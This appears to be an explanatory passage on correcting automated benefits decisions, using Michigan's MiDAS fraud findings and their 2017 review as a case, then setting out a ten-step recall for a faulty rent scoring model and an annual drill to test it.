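Michigan's unemployment system shows how badly automatic findings can go wrong, and how an agency can find the people affected. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if the claimant didn't answer in time, it could issue a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages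 and tax refunds.

The agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings in August 2015. After a federal lawsuit, it reviewed the fraud findings it had made since the launch, and announced the results in August 2017:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 wrong findings. The 93% figure in many accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 automatic findings.

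The error rate was about half as high when staff took part, but this doesn't prove that they prevented errors. The agency didn't assign cases at random, so staff may have handled clearer ones. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong.

The agency could carry out this review because it knew when it had made each finding and whether staff had taken part. It also reviewed the whole period instead of waiting for people to complain. A review limited to appeals would have missed the many claimants who had never seen the questionnaire because the agency had sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer used. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people who had lost money.

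### Recalling decisions that began with a faulty model

Suppose the benefits office discovers that rent model 3.2 misread the distance between a claimant's home and workplace. The version was in use for six months, scored 50,000 claims and selected 2,000 of them. A recall could follow these steps:

1. Take the version out of use. Pause debt collection and suspensions that began with it, and stop the automatic deletion of its records.
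2. Write down what went wrong, in which versions and between which dates.
3. List every claim the version scored, with the inputs, the score and the cut-off that applied that day.
4. Follow each selected claim forward to its files, decisions and letters, and to copies in other organisations.
5. Add every checked file from those six months that has no recorded origin.
6. Start with the people who are losing the most now, such as those facing eviction or a fraud charge.
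7. Have somebody who sees neither the score nor the earlier outcome decide each case again.
8. Repay the money, correct the file and write to the person, including people whose decision stays the same.
9. Send corrections to everyone who received the flag, and remove the affected results from the training data.
10. Trace a random sample of decisions that are *not* on the list, to see whether the recall missed any.

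The fifth step takes longer when files have lost their origin. The office checked 3,000 claims in those six months. If 10% of the files have lost their origin, a search for version 3.2 finds 1,800 of the 2,000 selected claims. The other 200 are among 300 files with a blank origin, and staff have to look through all 300 to find them. If the data team has kept the daily selection lists, it can find the 200 in minutes by matching claim numbers.

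The office also has to consider claimants whom the faulty version passed over. It can run a corrected model on the same 50,000 claims and check those that should have ranked near the top. The office may have underpaid some of these claimants, who won't know they have a reason to complain.

A decision can be correct even if the selection that led to it was faulty. If the lease shows a lower rent than the claim form, correcting the distance won't change that, and the office may be able to uphold its decision. If the fault was unlawful discrimination, as with the Dutch nationality indicator, the office may need a lawyer's opinion even when its finding is correct, because other people with the same error in their claims escaped a check because of their nationality.

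The office can practise a recall before it needs a real one. Once a year, somebody picks an old model version at random and asks the team for a list of every letter that began with it. The tester times the work and compares the list with the selection system's own count. If the team takes three weeks, or finds only 1,700 of the 2,000 claims the system selected, the office knows which hand-offs to repair before anyone is waiting for a refund.
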